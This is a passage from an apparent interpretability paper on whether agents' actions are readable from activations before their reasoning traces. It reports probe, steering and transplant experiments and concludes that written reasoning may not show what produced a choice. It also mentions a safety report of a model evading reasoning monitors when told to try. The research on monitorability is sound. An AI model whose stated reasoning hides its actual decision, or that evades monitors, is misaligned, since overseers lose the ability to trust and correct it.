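| Steering vector for a move | 3.6 |
| Random vector of the same size | 3.6 |
| A few dimensions copied from another run | 0 |
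| The whole activation state copied from another run, at one layer | 20.8 |

The activations must still affect the move, since everything a network outputs depends on them. But the transplants could replace most of a trace, while these edits changed at most 12 tokens, and the model could still read all the earlier ones. The probe also predicted how strongly the model preferred some move, not which one. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with steering, but they applied their vector throughout the response, and their model chose between only two options.

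### What early readability implies

An early probe reads a function of the history, because the model has not yet sampled anything. If the probe predicts the action well, the history already makes one action much more likely than the others. The factorised policy allows this, and different agents can have the same action probability p(a | h). For example, two agents might each call a tool 95% of the time for a certain request. The first does so regardless of what it writes. The second writes "a tool is needed" 95% of the time and always acts on what it wrote. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict both equally well. But if an experimenter inserts "no tool is needed", the first agent still calls the tool 95% of the time and the second never does. A confident early prediction therefore limits I(z; a | h), the information that the trace carries about the action, but doesn't determine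 it. When the chance of a call is 95%, the maximum is about 0.29 bits. The value is 0 for the first agent and 0.29 for the second, whose action depends entirely on its trace.

If software always picks the most probable token, the history fixes both the trace and the action, so the action is predictable in principle however much it depends on the trace. A prediction is more informative when it takes little computation, and a linear probe needs only one forward pass and a weighted sum. When the probe succeeds, and the prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the success, most of the computation that selects the action has probably happened in that one pass, and the model may not have needed written steps to reach that choice.

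A choice that is readable early can still change, so an early reading is better understood as a tendency than as a decision. The early and final probes for tool calls gave different results in up to a fifth of cases, and in the grid world the preferred move changed several times.

The results weaken the claim in the survey of agentic reasoning that an agent works in the space of traces before it commits to an action, because for some simple choices the action may be largely settled before the trace begins. They also weaken the assumption that a model decides when it announces its decision, since the grid-world agent had usually decided hundreds of tokens earlier. The steered tool calls show that a plausible reason in a trace isn't good evidence of what produced the choice, which matters for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview*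 (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which it was told to try.

None of these findings shows that the action is independent of the trace, and the grid-world transplants suggest that it depends on the trace. An experiment could combine the two methods by selecting histories where an early probe is confident, sampling many traces from the same model, and looking for the rare ones that contradict the probe's prediction. If the action matched the trace in those runs, the probe would have predicted what the model was likely to write, and the action would still have depended on the text. If the action matched the probe's prediction instead, the written reasoning would not have determined the choice.
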